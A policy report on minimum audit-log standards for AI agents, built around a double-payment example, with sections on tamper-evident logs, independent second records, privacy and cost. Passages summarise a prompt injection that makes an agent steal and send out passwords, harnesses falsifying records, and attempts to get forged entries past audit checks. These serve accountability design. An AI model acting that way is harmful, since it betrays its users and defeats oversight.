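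| Versions | Exact versions of the model, the harness and the tool | Which software was involved, and who else uses it? | Model provider; developers of the harness and tool |
| Sources | References to the documents and tool results that the model had received, with a fingerprint of each | What information could have influenced the action? | Harness |

The last column includes several parties because the harness does not have all the information. Kühlewind and Birkholz divide the work similarly, with software on the user's side recording instructions and approvals, the agent recording its actions and delegations, and the outside service recording what it received and did. They want the service to record the request as it arrived, not as the agent describes it. In a dispute, this independent record of the outcome is more useful than the harness's own entry.

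The Approval and Outcome fields have explicit values for "missing" and "unknown" because a blank is ambiguous. Nian and colleagues describe this problem in logs of task stages, where a missing entry may mean that the stage didn't happen or that nobody recorded it.

Some fields in the four proposals fail the test. A risk assessment matters only if it influenced a decision, so it can go into the Check field. Withdrawing an agent's access is a separate event and needs its own record. Sharif's optional fields for the estimated cost of an action and the agent's own risk score may help the company that runs the agent, but neither determines whether the agent complied or who was responsible. Signatures and links between entries protect the whole log, so separate rules on tampering can cover them.

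Whoever drafts the standard will have to define more than thirteen items, because the Terms field needs a short list of details for each type of action. For an email, these might be the recipients, the attachments and a fingerprint of the text. For a deletion, they would identify what the agent deleted. A complete payment record would contain about 25 values across the thirteen fields.

### The complete record of the double payment

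The manufacturer's two payment records could look like this.

| Field | First payment | Second payment |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | purchasing-agent, glove manufacturer | Same |
| Delegation chain | Employee 117 → purchasing-agent | Same |
| Limits | 40 boxes of gloves; €2,000 for the whole task; expires 31 October | Same |
| Task | T-88 | T-88 |
| Action | Payment, through the bank | Same |
| Terms | Supplier's account, €1,840.00, invoice 4471 | Same |
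| Request | R-501 | R-502 |
| Time sent | 12 October 2026, 09:14:02, UTC+2 | 12 October 2026, 09:14:41, UTC+2 |
| Check | Spending limit, version 3: allowed | Spending limit, version 3: allowed |
| Approval | Not required: established supplier | Same |
| Outcome | Unknown at 09:14:32, no reply from bank | Confirmed at 09:14:43 by bank |
| Versions | model-a 3.1; harness 5.2; payment tool 1.4 | Same |
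| Sources | Employee's instruction; invoice 4471 | The same, plus a list of recent payments from 09:14:37 |

The bank's records also show that it carried out R-502 at 09:14:43 and R-501 at 09:15:32. An auditor's program can find the duplicate by looking for two completed payments of the same invoice, and it can also find the error that allowed the second payment. The first payment might still have gone through, so the agent could be sure of only €160 of its remaining budget. But the check allowed another €1,840, evidently because it compared each payment separately with a limit that applied to the whole task.

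The request identifier is the most important field for determining responsibility. The bank's two entries have the same payee, amount and invoice, so without the identifier, two explanations fit them equally well. The bank may have carried out each request once, in which case the manufacturer's agent caused the duplicate by sending a second request before it received the result of the first. Or the bank may have lost the first request and carried out the second one twice, in which case the duplicate was the bank's error. The timestamps can't show which happened, because a late entry could be either a delayed first request or a repeat of the second.

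Other missing fields would leave narrower questions open. Without the limits, nobody could show that the agent had exceeded its authority, since the employee might have allowed it to spend €4,000. Without the version of the payment tool, the manufacturer could not tell whether the tool offered an idempotency key at the time. The harness developer probably should have used the key if there was one, but otherwise the tool's provider may bear more of the responsibility.

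Even the complete record does not determine who has to pay. The bank answered late, and whether that makes it partly liable depends on its contract and payment law. But the parties would agree on the facts and argue only about their consequences.

### Whether to require the model's reasoning

An investigator would want to read what the model wrote before the second payment. Suppose its reasoning included the sentence "The first request may still be pending, but the supplier wants the money today." The agent would then have recognised the risk and accepted it, which needs a different fix than if it had never considered the risk. The incident investigators discussed earlier wanted reasoning traces for this purpose, and the conversation format from Birkholz and colleagues can record them.

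Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out. They argue that it varies between providers and model versions, that it raises intellectual property and privacy concerns, and that a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. That variation is a serious obstacle to a common format, because a field needs a stable meaning and reasoning text does not have one.

Models' written reasoning may also become less informative. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. If models start to write down less of their reasoning, a mandatory reasoning field would often be empty or uninformative. One system in the survey by Wang and colleagues reconstructs possible reasoning afterwards from an agent's inputs and outputs, but investigators should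 treat the result as an inference, not as a record.

The test favours leaving reasoning out of the minimum, because nobody needs it to decide whether a payment was within its limit, had approval or went through. If visible reasoning becomes scarce, however, investigators will have more reason to keep what exists, particularly after a serious incident. A separate duty to preserve any available reasoning after an incident would keep most of its value without requiring every company to record it for every action.

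### Whether to require full prompts and content

The best reason to keep the full text is that nobody knows in advance which sentence will matter. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a programmer asks an agent to summarise reports of software problems, and one report contains hidden instructions. The agent follows the instructions, reads the programmer's passwords for a cloud service and sends them to an outsider. Its log shows a series of normal-looking tool calls, and nothing in it connects reading the passwords to sending them. A log that included the full text would reveal the hidden instructions at once.

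But full text also contains trade secrets and the personal data of people who have nothing to do with the incident. Surapani and colleagues warn that a log containing all of it becomes a valuable target for thieves. In Chen and colleagues' scenario, a complete log would have stored a second copy of the stolen passwords.

Full text is also a poor substitute for separate fields. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in artificial logs and compared searching the text with searching named fields. A text search for one particular automatic check returned 79 entries, and a text search for a delegation returned 13. Only one entry was correct in each case, and searching the named fields returned only that entry. The researchers wrote both the failures and the queries, and they compared their format with plain logs instead of a mature product, so the size of the advantage may not carry over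 to real incidents. Some advantage is plausible, since people often mention approvals and delegations when none is taking place.

As a compromise, the Sources field contains a reference to each document and a hash, a short code calculated from the document's text. Changing one character changes the code, so an investigator who obtains the document can check that it is the version the agent read. In Chen and colleagues' scenario, the record of the outgoing message would list both the problem report and the password file as sources, which would supply the missing connection. However, nobody can recover a document from its hash, so if the company has deleted the report, the investigator knows that the agent read something but not what it contained.

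### What a record of human approval can prove

Many rules that companies and legislators want for agents require a person's approval, so an approval field easily passes the test. But an entry reading "approved" can suggest more human control than there was, since an employee who approves 200 requests a day may click without reading them.

Kasselman and colleagues want the system that issues permissions to confirm authorisation, for example by sending a request to the employee's phone, rather than accept a click in the agent's own interface. This protects against a faulty or compromised harness that invents approvals, but it does not show that the employee understood the request. Surapani and colleagues make a similar distinction for digital signatures, which can prove that a key's holder approved something but not that they intended the particular action that followed. The gap between approval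 and intent grows when someone approves a broad goal and an agent chooses the steps.

Recording what the person saw narrows this gap, and Bindschaedler and colleagues include it in their approval field. An employee might click the same button after reading "Approve next step?" or "Pay €1,840 for invoice 4471? An earlier attempt may still go through", but only the second message warns of the risk of paying twice. If the log shows that the employee saw the first message, the company that designed the screen bears more of the responsibility and the employee less. Without the text, the approval field could shift blame to whoever clicked.

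The field also creates a record of employees' working habits, which managers could use to measure how quickly each person makes decisions. A pseudonym or staff number, which the employer can link to a name when there is a reason, reduces this problem but does not remove it.

### Which actions need a record

Nian and colleagues count tool calls, external requests, file operations, database queries, approvals and delegations as potentially relevant to an audit. That is a sensible range for a company choosing its own controls. As a legal minimum it would repeat the problem of the financial audit trail, whose volume grew to ten times the forecast. Surapani and colleagues suggest capturing full detail for high-risk actions and a summary for the rest. A law could apply the same idea by requiring the thirteen fields only when an agent:

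- moves money, or makes or accepts a binding offer
- sends personal or confidential data to another organisation
- changes or deletes records on which other people rely
- receives, passes on or loses authority
- attempts any of these actions and a check or a person stops it

Blocked attempts belong on the list because they can change how an auditor interprets the agent's later actions. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a check stops an agent's email, the agent changes the text and tries again, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the email that went out, the auditor cannot tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the rule.

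Under this list, reading a document would not need its own record, since the document appears in the Sources field if an important action follows. The list would miss an agent that reads something it has no right to see and then does nothing with it. Hospitals and banks may need a separate rule for such cases, and many already log who opens a patient's or customer's file.

The timing of the record matters too, because if the harness writes an entry only after an action, a crash in the middle of a payment leaves no entry. For systems that the EU classes as high-risk, Sharif requires an entry before any action that changes something outside the system. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. Nian and colleagues report that a gateway built by members of their own team, which checks and records each tool call before it runs, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes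 at least a second to respond.

Under these rules the glove purchase would produce four records: the employee's instruction, the order and the two payments. The harness would open each payment record before sending the request and add the outcome once it was known. Checking a payment's status would not create another record.

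## Deciding who writes the record, so that others can check it

A record can have all thirteen minimum fields and still be false. Suppose the manufacturer's harness doesn't log the first payment, R-501. The log then shows one payment of €1,840 for invoice 4471, within the limit and confirmed by the bank. A format checker would accept this log because it can only examine entries that exist. It would also accept an invented approval if the staff number and time were in the right format.

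Standards drafters usually respond by asking for tamper-evident logs, as Kasselman and colleagues do. These logs are easy to add and worth having, but they protect an entry only after it has been written.

### How hash chains and signatures work

A hash chain uses the same kind of short code as the Sources field. The harness calculates each entry's code from the entry's content and the previous entry's code. The four records of the glove purchase might look like this, with invented four-character codes instead of the usual 64-character ones.

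| Entry | Content | Previous code | Own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employee 117 gives instruction, limit €2,000 | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | Order for 40 boxes, €1,840 | a41c | 7be2 |
| 3 | Payment R-501, outcome unknown | 7be2 | 19d0 |
| 4 | Payment R-502, confirmed | 19d0 | c85f |

If someone later raises the limit in entry 1 to €4,000, its code changes from a41c to, say, 5e07. Entry 2 still contains a41c, so anyone who recalculates the codes will notice the mismatch. To hide the change, the forger has to update the code in entry 2, which changes entry 2's own code, and so on to the end of the log. A computer can do this in a fraction of a second. If the manufacturer holds the only copy, it can change any entry, or delete entry 3, and rebuild a chain that passes every test.

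A digital signature links an entry to whoever signed it. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the private key and the entry's hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed that exact text. A manufacturer that signs its entries would find it hard to deny having written them, but it can sign a false entry as easily as a true one, and it can also sign a rebuilt chain.

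An outside witness can stop a manufacturer from rebuilding the log undetected. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes a logging package whose developer, Brian Kuan, proposes that an outsider regularly store the number of entries and the latest hash. Once somebody else holds "4 entries, c85f", the manufacturer can no longer remove entry 3 unnoticed. Kuan hopes to fund the project by running such a witness service.

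Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their checkpoints on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Their recorder takes 100 entries at a time, hashes them in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one code remains. To prove that a payment was in the batch, the manufacturer need only disclose that entry and about seven intermediate codes, so the other 99 entries stay private. In tests, the full system caught every edited, deleted or reordered entry. It added 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry, and publication cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries. The researchers consider a blockchain justified when the parties have not agreed on a neutral witness in advance. A law could name that witness, and a simpler timestamping service might then be enough.

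### Integrity and completeness

These techniques protect a log's integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the entries since the harness wrote them. Completeness means that every relevant action has an entry, and a hash chain cannot establish that. A harness that skipped R-501 would chain the other three entries correctly, and the witness would store the number three. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals and warn that new entries may be false once an attacker controls the machine.

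*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which a log is complete "by construction" because the system cannot carry out a designated action until it has stored a log entry for it. Telling the agent to log its own actions does not qualify, since a faulty agent could act and skip the entry. For the glove purchase, a separate gateway could hold the bank password, write the entry and only then send the payment. This works only if the agent has no other way to pay, such as a browser in which the employee is logged in to the bank.

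### How often records mislead, and who notices

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone who was not present during an agent's run can check its record. They first had AI models read the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, mostly built for programming, and cite a file and line for every verdict. None of the frameworks kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept a log to which the software only added entries, and the other thirteen did not. A second company's model agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and also found no record that an outsider could check in this way.

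The researchers then ran five of these harnesses on fourteen programming tasks, eight that recreated failures from real incidents and six from an established benchmark. They did 140 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 140 with a DeepSeek model, and 84 with GPT-5.5, which they used with only three of the harnesses.

One harness, SWE-agent, produced incomplete records even when nobody tampered with them. It accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends more, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejections for this or one other reason left gaps in the records of 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5, and nothing in the records revealed them. These gaps matter less than a missing record of a payment would, because SWE-agent never carried out the rejected calls. Of 365 unaltered records from all the harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader,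 and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

The researchers also made another harness, aider, write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. They had given aider a hash chain over its own record, and the chain verified in all 28 runs.

Researchers tested readers by altering 115 records, removing, rewriting or inventing one item in each. Three AI models and a panel of twenty people then judged the altered copies and the originals. No person or model session saw both versions of the same record.

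| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Unaltered originals flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but an auditor who relied on it would also have accused many honest companies. The researchers had refined the alterations until a strong model could not pick them out side by side, so clumsier forgeries would be easier to spot. Newer models may do better, but no reader can find an omission that leaves no trace in the record.

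The models were much better at explaining what had gone wrong in the program, which they did correctly in 74% to 91% of runs. But the share of their citations that they described as corroborated was 18 to 55 percentage points too high, because many of those citations were only to the agent's own words. An AI auditor's confident summary of a harness's log is therefore a poor substitute for a second source.

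### Comparing the record with an outside ledger

Dai and colleagues also kept a ledger that the harness could not write to. A logging proxy between the harness and the model copied every message, and a separate program recorded every process started and every file changed. A script then compared the ledger with the harness's record, treating anything found only in the ledger as an omission and anything found only in the harness's record as an invention or a change.

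For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers fixed all the comparison rules before any record existed. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. In 15 of those 84, it also found tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped.

However, on an earlier set of runs, the rules named in advance flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, mostly because the last output of a run never goes back to the model and so was missing from that part of the ledger. Adding further exceptions reduced that number to one. Each harness's format also needed its own script of 15 to 26 lines to split the record into comparable items. A common format would remove that work, but the scripts handled five formats without one. The study is therefore stronger evidence for requiring a second record than for requiring a common format.

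All the tasks were programming jobs of at most seven minutes. The researchers assumed that the ledger's operator was honest, though a dishonest one could rewrite it. As a check, they retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched the ledger.

The source of the second record also matters. In 14 further runs, the researchers had the harness falsify what the model saw as well, by changing a failed test result to a pass. The copy of the model's messages then contained the same false result. The process log exposed it in all 11 runs that had a failed test to misreport.

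### A claim about emails, with five states of evidence

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives an invented example. A firm's agent summarises documents and emails them, and the firm states that "a person approves every external email". Nobody can check this statement, because it doesn't specify a period, define approval or identify any records.

They therefore narrow the claim to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Each email must fall within a grant, which is a permission issued by the firm's authorisation server. The grant must name the recipient and contain the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must have approved it beforehand. Three records are relevant to the claim: the agent's log, the authorisation server's list of grants and the mail gateway's list of deliveries.

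The auditor can reach three verdicts. The claim is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every such email and that each email complied. It is contradicted if the records prove at least one violation. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

| State | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | Undecidable: settings do not show what the agent sent |
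| B | All three records agree on one email, its recipient and its attachment | This email complied, but the claim depends on the others too |
| C | An employee confirmed an email in the agent's chat window and the gateway delivered it, but the server's complete list has no grant for it | Claim contradicted |
| D | The agent's entry for an email names no grant and has no shared identifier, and the server has lost its list for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
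| E | The agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account | Undecidable for the fourth email, since a person may have used the same account |

In state C, the firm's policy requires a grant, but the only evidence of approval is a line written by the agent's own interface. Even so, the employee may well have wanted to send the email. In state D, the missing record is not necessarily a violation, because a valid grant may have existed before the server lost its list.

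Zhao and colleagues prove that an auditor cannot reach "supported" from the agent's log alone. In one possible version of March, the agent sends two emails, both with grants. In another, it also sends a third without a grant and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both versions, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second version and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, which leaves "undecidable". Signing the log makes no difference, because the signed logs would be identical too. The gateway's list would differ, because it would show three deliveries in the second version.

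The proof assumes that the outside writer is accurate and that the agent's operator may omit actions but never invents them. If the operator could also invent actions, a claim would be even harder to support. A second record is not enough by itself, because the agent might have sent an email by a route that bypasses the gateway. Zhao and colleagues have not tested how well auditors can apply the method to real companies.

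In the example, the gateway and the authorisation server belong to the same firm as the agent, though other teams run them. That may be independent enough for an internal audit. For a regulator, or a bank in a dispute with the firm, a record is independent only if it is written by a party or component that neither the agent nor its operator controls.

### Who could be the second writer

| Second writer | What it sees | Independence | Main cost |
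|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Messages to the model and its replies, including the tool calls it requests | Usually a separate company, but its own model may be at fault | Storing large amounts of confidential text |
| Tool or payment service | The request as it arrived, and what the service did with it | Usually a separate company, but possibly the other side in a dispute | Small for a bank that already keeps records; higher for a small service |
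| Authorisation server | Who granted which permission, and when | Often belongs to the operator | Linking each approval to a particular action |
| Network gateway | Every request sent through it, if it can read the contents | Usually belongs to the operator | An extra component on every route, with access to sensitive data |

The bank is the best party to record a payment because only it knows whether the money moved. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that every service an agent calls should sign a receipt with its own key. The service would encrypt the receipt so that only the agent's owner could read it, and publish it in a public log. Each receipt would contain the type of action, hashes of the request and the reply, the result and the time. A harness could leave R-501 out of its own log but could not remove the bank's receipt.

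Figuera, who is developing this protocol, acknowledges three weaknesses. An action that involves no outside service produces no receipt, a service can collude with the operator, and services currently have no reason to issue receipts. A legal duty to issue them would provide one. The bank may also have reason to misstate what happened, since its late reply contributed to the double payment. But the manufacturer and the bank have opposing interests in that dispute, so they are unlikely to record the same false account.

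A service also needs to know which agent it is dealing with. *Workload Authorization Grant*, an exploratory draft by an Anthropic employee (Carleton, 2026), explains that platforms hosting many agents for one customer often give them all the same credential, because the person who creates an agent usually isn't allowed to issue new credentials. With a shared credential, the bank could record that one of the manufacturer's agents had paid, but not which one. The draft proposes that the platform vouch for each agent under a permanent identifier unique to that agent.

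An authorisation server is the natural choice to record approvals. The draft design by Kasselman and colleagues, which an IETF working group has now adopted, includes transaction tokens. A token can carry a payment's amount and a unique identifier, and nobody can reuse it for a different amount. But the draft's minimum audit fields omit the amount, so auditors might still be unable to tell what a permission covered.

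A signed authorisation record could fill this gap. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes pairing a signed "Permit", which contains a hash of the approved request, with a "Closure Record", which contains a hash of the request actually sent. If the employee approved €1,840 and the harness sent €18,400, the two hashes would differ. Munoz's employer, Keel API, has built a first version, but it does not yet fill in the field for the person the agent acts for. The two records also don't show what the bank did with the request.

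Model providers already hold many of the relevant messages, and the 708 matching copies in *Hearsay* show that an investigator can use them. But some customers have agreements that the provider will store nothing, and a company that runs an open model on its own servers has no outside provider.

A gateway is most useful where the recipients are too numerous or too distant to regulate, as with email. It gives outsiders little assurance if the operator controls it. Figuera criticises several existing products for signing their receipts on a component the operator controls. Hiring a vendor to run the gateway may not be enough either, since some truck-log providers allegedly erased driving time on request.

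### Matching the two records

A second record is useful only if someone can match its entries with those in the first, which is simple when both records use the same request identifiers. Suppose the manufacturer's harness omitted R-501 and recorded a third payment, R-503, that was never made.

| Request | Manufacturer's log | Bank's records | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-501 | No entry | Paid at 09:15:32 | The harness omitted it |
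| R-502 | Confirmed at 09:14:43 | Paid at 09:14:43 | The records agree |
| R-503 | Confirmed at 09:20:10 | No entry | The harness invented it, or the bank's records are incomplete |

Without the identifier, a program could not tell an omitted request from one that the bank had carried out twice.

Each identifier must also be unique. Dai and colleagues gave an AI model their comparison rules and asked it to get false entries past them. It failed in all 65 attempts with new text but succeeded in all 35 that copied a genuine sentence. After a small repair, a stricter version of the rules, which lets each outside entry match only one entry in the record, stopped all 50 further attempts. A request identifier that the bank accepts only once would have the same effect. The bank could also refuse any agent's payment request that lacks an identifier, much as EU investment firms refuse to trade for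 companies without an LEI.

Identifiers create a privacy risk. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that one identifier passed to every service would let those services link a user's activities. They suggest using a different identifier for each service, or encrypting the shared one so that only an auditor can read it. The manufacturer could give the bank R-501 and keep the task identifier, T-88, in its own log.

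### What a legal text would have to name

Some companies may adopt better records without a law. Kuan told Zorz that vendors choose tamper-evident logs because "it closes deals", though most users of his package so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out. A vendor can seal its own log without anyone's help. A second record is harder to obtain, because it requires work from another company that may gain little from it. Zhao and colleagues recommend that standards name a second writer for every type of consequential action and that companies regularly compare the two records. A law that adopted this idea would have to settle:

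- which actions need a second record
- who writes it for each type of action, and which ties to the operator rule a writer out
- who creates the request identifier, and whether the recipient must store and return it
- who compares the records, how often, and who learns of any differences
- who outside the company holds the entry count and latest hash
- what happens when a record is missing

The third item means the law must bind some recipients as well as the companies that run agents. Otherwise the manufacturer could send R-501 to a bank that discards it. Banks are a practical place to start because they already keep payment records under supervision. A small foreign supplier would be much harder to regulate, so a gateway on the buyer's side may be the only realistic way to get a second record of the messages exchanged with that supplier.

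Zhao and colleagues treat a missing record as a separate failure of record-keeping and leave open whether the action itself was a violation. If a law did the same but punished the loss only lightly, a company that had broken a serious rule might prefer to lose the evidence. But a law that treated every gap as proof of a violation could make a company guilty of something it never did because a hard disk failed. A court could instead consider whether the company had an outside copy, how quickly it reported the loss and whether the missing entries were the ones in dispute.

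## Setting limits on content, storage, access and cost

Keeping a second record of each action makes a false log easier to expose, but it also stores the same data in two places. Much of that data concerns people who never agreed to its collection. If the manufacturer's agent searches a mailbox for invoice 4471, its log may include a salesperson's apology for replying late after a hospital visit. The log of an agent that shops for an individual can reveal that person's medicines, debts and travel plans.

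### Data minimisation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for a stated purpose, a principle called data minimisation. It also limits how long an organisation may keep the data. A statutory duty to log would give a company a legal basis for its records, but it would not exempt them from minimisation, because the statute itself would have to serve a public interest and be proportionate.

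If the purpose is to establish who paid whom and on whose authority, the log needs the employee's staff number, the amount and the invoice number, but not the hospital visit. A short list of required fields settles in advance much of what to record and what to leave out. Vague duties can instead lead organisations to keep more. In *AI compliance*, a podcast on record-keeping in finance (Diana, Craparo and colleagues, 2026), one lawyer describes organisations that keep material from Microsoft's AI assistant for longer because they do not know how regulators will react.

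Companies can also protect the data they do keep, though each method gives something up.

| Method | What an investigator can still do | What the method gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Read the remaining text | The deleted text, permanently |
| Hash of a document | Check whether a document is the one the agent read | The content, unless someone still has the document |
| Pseudonym | Link records about the same person | The person's identity, unless someone has the key |
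| Encryption | Read everything with the key | Everything, if the key is lost |

Redaction can remove evidence. Chen and colleagues describe a scenario in which a problem report contains hidden instructions, and a filter that deleted the report's text would delete those instructions too. A document's hash is of little use once the document is gone, and an agent can destroy files. The hidden instructions in that scenario include deleting the project's version history.

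Hashing short values offers little privacy. There are only 200,000 possible amounts between €0.01 and €2,000, so a computer can hash them all in about a second and find the one that matches. The same attack works on staff numbers and telephone numbers. Mixing a secret key into the calculation stops outsiders from doing this, but the result is still personal data under the GDPR if the company holding it can link it to someone.

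Encryption allows finer control. In the system built by Bindschaedler and colleagues, each entry has its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive only those three keys. But each key derives from a key for the whole batch, and a court that obtains the batch key can read every entry in the batch. For the same reason, the company can't delete an entry by destroying its key if it can still recalculate that key from the batch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR.

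### The Data Retention Directive

The EU has already tried compulsory records on a huge scale, for telephone and internet use. Telephone companies had begun to store less data about calls because customers with flat-rate tariffs did not need itemised bills. After the bombings in Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005, the EU adopted the Data Retention Directive in March 2006. It required member states to make telephone and internet providers keep certain data for between six months and two years:

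- who contacted whom, including subscribers' names and addresses
- when the communication took place and how long it lasted
- the service and equipment they used
- where a mobile phone was at the start of a call

The list included unanswered calls, but the Directive prohibited keeping the content of any communication. The data were to be used to investigate serious crime, which each country defined for itself.

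An Irish campaign group and more than 11,000 people in Austria challenged the rules, and on 8 April 2014 the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) struck the Directive down in *Digital Rights Ireland*. The Court accepted that fighting serious crime is a legitimate aim. It also found that the Directive left the essence of the right to privacy intact because it excluded the content of communications. But the Court considered the interference particularly serious because contacts, times and places together can reveal a person's habits, home, movements and relationships.

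The Data Retention Directive covered practically everyone, including people with no connection to any crime. It did not require a court or independent body to approve access, and it applied the same range of retention periods to all data, regardless of how useful they were. Its security rules were weak, and providers could store the data outside the EU. IPPT's *Data Retention Directive invalid because it exceeds the limits of proportionality* (2014) reports that the Court found the Directive disproportionate and lacking in clear and precise rules. SCL's *Data Retention Directive Declared Invalid* (2014) explains that the ruling applied from the date the Directive took effect.

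Many countries kept their own retention laws, and only three of the 18 covered by Cullen International's *Update on national data retention laws in Europe* (2025) had none in force. The legal limits are still changing. In September 2026 an Advocate General, whose advice does not bind the CJEU, suggested that general retention could be lawful if providers kept categories of data strictly apart, so that nobody could combine them into a picture of someone's life. He still found a Belgian law incompatible with EU law, partly because it let providers extend the retention period and decide which data they needed to keep, according to the CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026).

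A law on agent logs would mostly cover the actions of businesses, and different EU legislation would apply, so these cases do not determine whether it would be valid. They do suggest that a log can be harmful even without content, and that a law with a short, precise list of fields would be easier to defend on privacy grounds than one that lets companies choose the fields.

### Whether the retained data helped solve crimes

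The European Commission's *Evaluation report on the Data Retention Directive (Directive 2006/24/EC)* (2011) called retained data a valuable tool. Finland rated the data important or essential in 56% of 3,405 requests, and the Netherlands reported that they had been decisive in 24 court judgments over seven months. These figures show that investigators used the data, but not how many cases they would have solved without them.

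Germany provided a rough test when its constitutional court annulled the national data retention law in 2010. *Schutzlücken nach dem Wegfall der Vorratsdatenspeicherung* (Albrecht, 2012) summarises a Max Planck Institute study that could not link any change in the share of crimes solved to the end of retention. Spot comparisons with Switzerland, which had required retention for about ten years, also showed no difference in success at solving crimes. But such statistics would have shown only a drastic fall. Investigators in all the departments interviewed considered the data indispensable.

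More recent evidence is more favourable to data retention. *Crime Prevention Effects of Data Retention Policies* (Maennig and Wilhelm, 2023) compared 147 regions in 12 countries that introduced or abolished retention at different times. Two years after retention was introduced, total crime and property crime were each about 8% lower than in regions still without it. After countries abolished retention, property crime rose by a similar amount. The study found no reliable effect on violent crime.

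These results depend heavily on the method. A more common statistical technique, applied to the same data, suggested that retention slightly increased crime, though the researchers give good reasons to think it is biased here. Regions in the same country also changed their law on the same day, so the 147 regions provide far fewer than 147 independent tests. The University of Hamburg's *The Impact of Data Retention on Crime* (2026) reports that the share of crimes solved rose only slightly and that most of the effect came from deterrence.

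Police often need telephone data to identify an unknown suspect, but that is not the main use of agent logs, because the manufacturer already knows that its own agent and the bank were involved. This favours requiring known parties to keep a few facts over keeping everything about everyone.

### Where to keep the logs

Any large store of logs attracts thieves, whoever runs it.

| Who stores the logs | Main advantage | Main weakness | Example of a breach |
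|---|---|---|---|
| The company that runs the agent | No additional copy | It can withhold or delete records | In 2025 researchers found a DeepSeek database, open to anyone, with over a million log lines, including chats and secret keys |
| A third party | The operator cannot quietly change the stored copy | One theft can affect many clients | In 2024 AT&T disclosed that thieves had copied call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers from a cloud platform |
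| A regulator | Staff can search across companies | The largest target, and a means of state surveillance | In 2016 hackers took unpublished company results from the SEC's filing system, and traders used them |

Logs can also reveal trade secrets. The manufacturer's Limits field contains the €2,000 ceiling. If the supplier could read that field, it would know it could have charged €160 more for the gloves. Full prompts may contain a company's whole negotiating strategy.

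These risks are a reason to leave the detailed log with the company that runs the agent and give an outsider only the entry count and latest hash. This avoids creating a single database of every company's purchases, but it also prevents a regulator from searching the whole market for suspicious patterns. The main weakness is that a company may delay handing over its log or refuse to, so disclosure needs enforceable deadlines.

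### What storage costs

Suppose a large company's agents take a million recordable actions a day, and the company keeps each record for six months, or 183 days. Suppose also that a minimum record takes 1 kB and a full one, with prompts and documents, takes 100 kB. The 1 kB figure is plausible because the structured records that Bindschaedler and colleagues tested averaged 512 bytes, compared with 272 for a plain log entry.

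The calculation below assumes one uncompressed copy, storage at $0.023 per gigabyte per month and a one-off charge of $0.50 per gigabyte to load data into a searchable service. Both prices are close to Amazon's US list prices in 2025.

| | Minimum record | Full content |
|---|---|---|
| New data per day | 1 GB | 100 GB |
| Data in storage after six months | 183 GB | 18.3 TB |
| Storage per year, once full | $51 | $5,050 |
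| Loading per year | $183 | $18,250 |
| Total per million actions | $0.64 | $64 |

Backup copies and heavy searching could multiply these amounts, but a minimum record would remain cheap. Storing full content costs a hundred times as much, though a company with a million consequential actions a day could probably afford that too. Privacy and security are stronger objections to storing full content than cost is.

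Proving that records have not been altered can cost more than keeping them. Publishing a hash for every 100 entries on a cheap blockchain would cost the company about $8,400 a year, at the rate of $2.30 per 100,000 entries that Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated. Batches of 1,000 would reduce that to about $840, but would give an intruder more time to alter entries before their hashes are published. On Ethereum's main network, batches of 100 would cost about $25 million a year.

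### The burden on small firms and open-source developers

A shop whose agent takes 50 recordable actions a day would accumulate only about 9 MB of data in six months. Its main costs would be setting up the software, finding records when someone asks for them, and getting legal advice.

Retrieval can matter a lot, as telephone data show. The Commission cited a study that estimated the costs for an internet provider with half a million customers.

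| Task | Initial cost | Running cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Retaining data | €375,240 in the first year | €9,870 |
| Retrieving data for authorities | €131,190 | €28,960 |

Running the retrieval system cost almost three times as much as running the storage. The European Commission also reported that unit costs were lower for larger operators and in countries that had standardised how authorities and operators exchanged data. The lower costs in those countries are evidence for a common format, at least for the copies that companies hand over, but smaller operators are at a disadvantage because their unit costs are higher.

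Britain and Finland reimbursed both equipment and running costs, while several other countries paid only running costs or nothing. Both also exempted small operators, arguing that the costs would exceed the benefits to law enforcement. Elsewhere, some small operators shared facilities or hired specialists.

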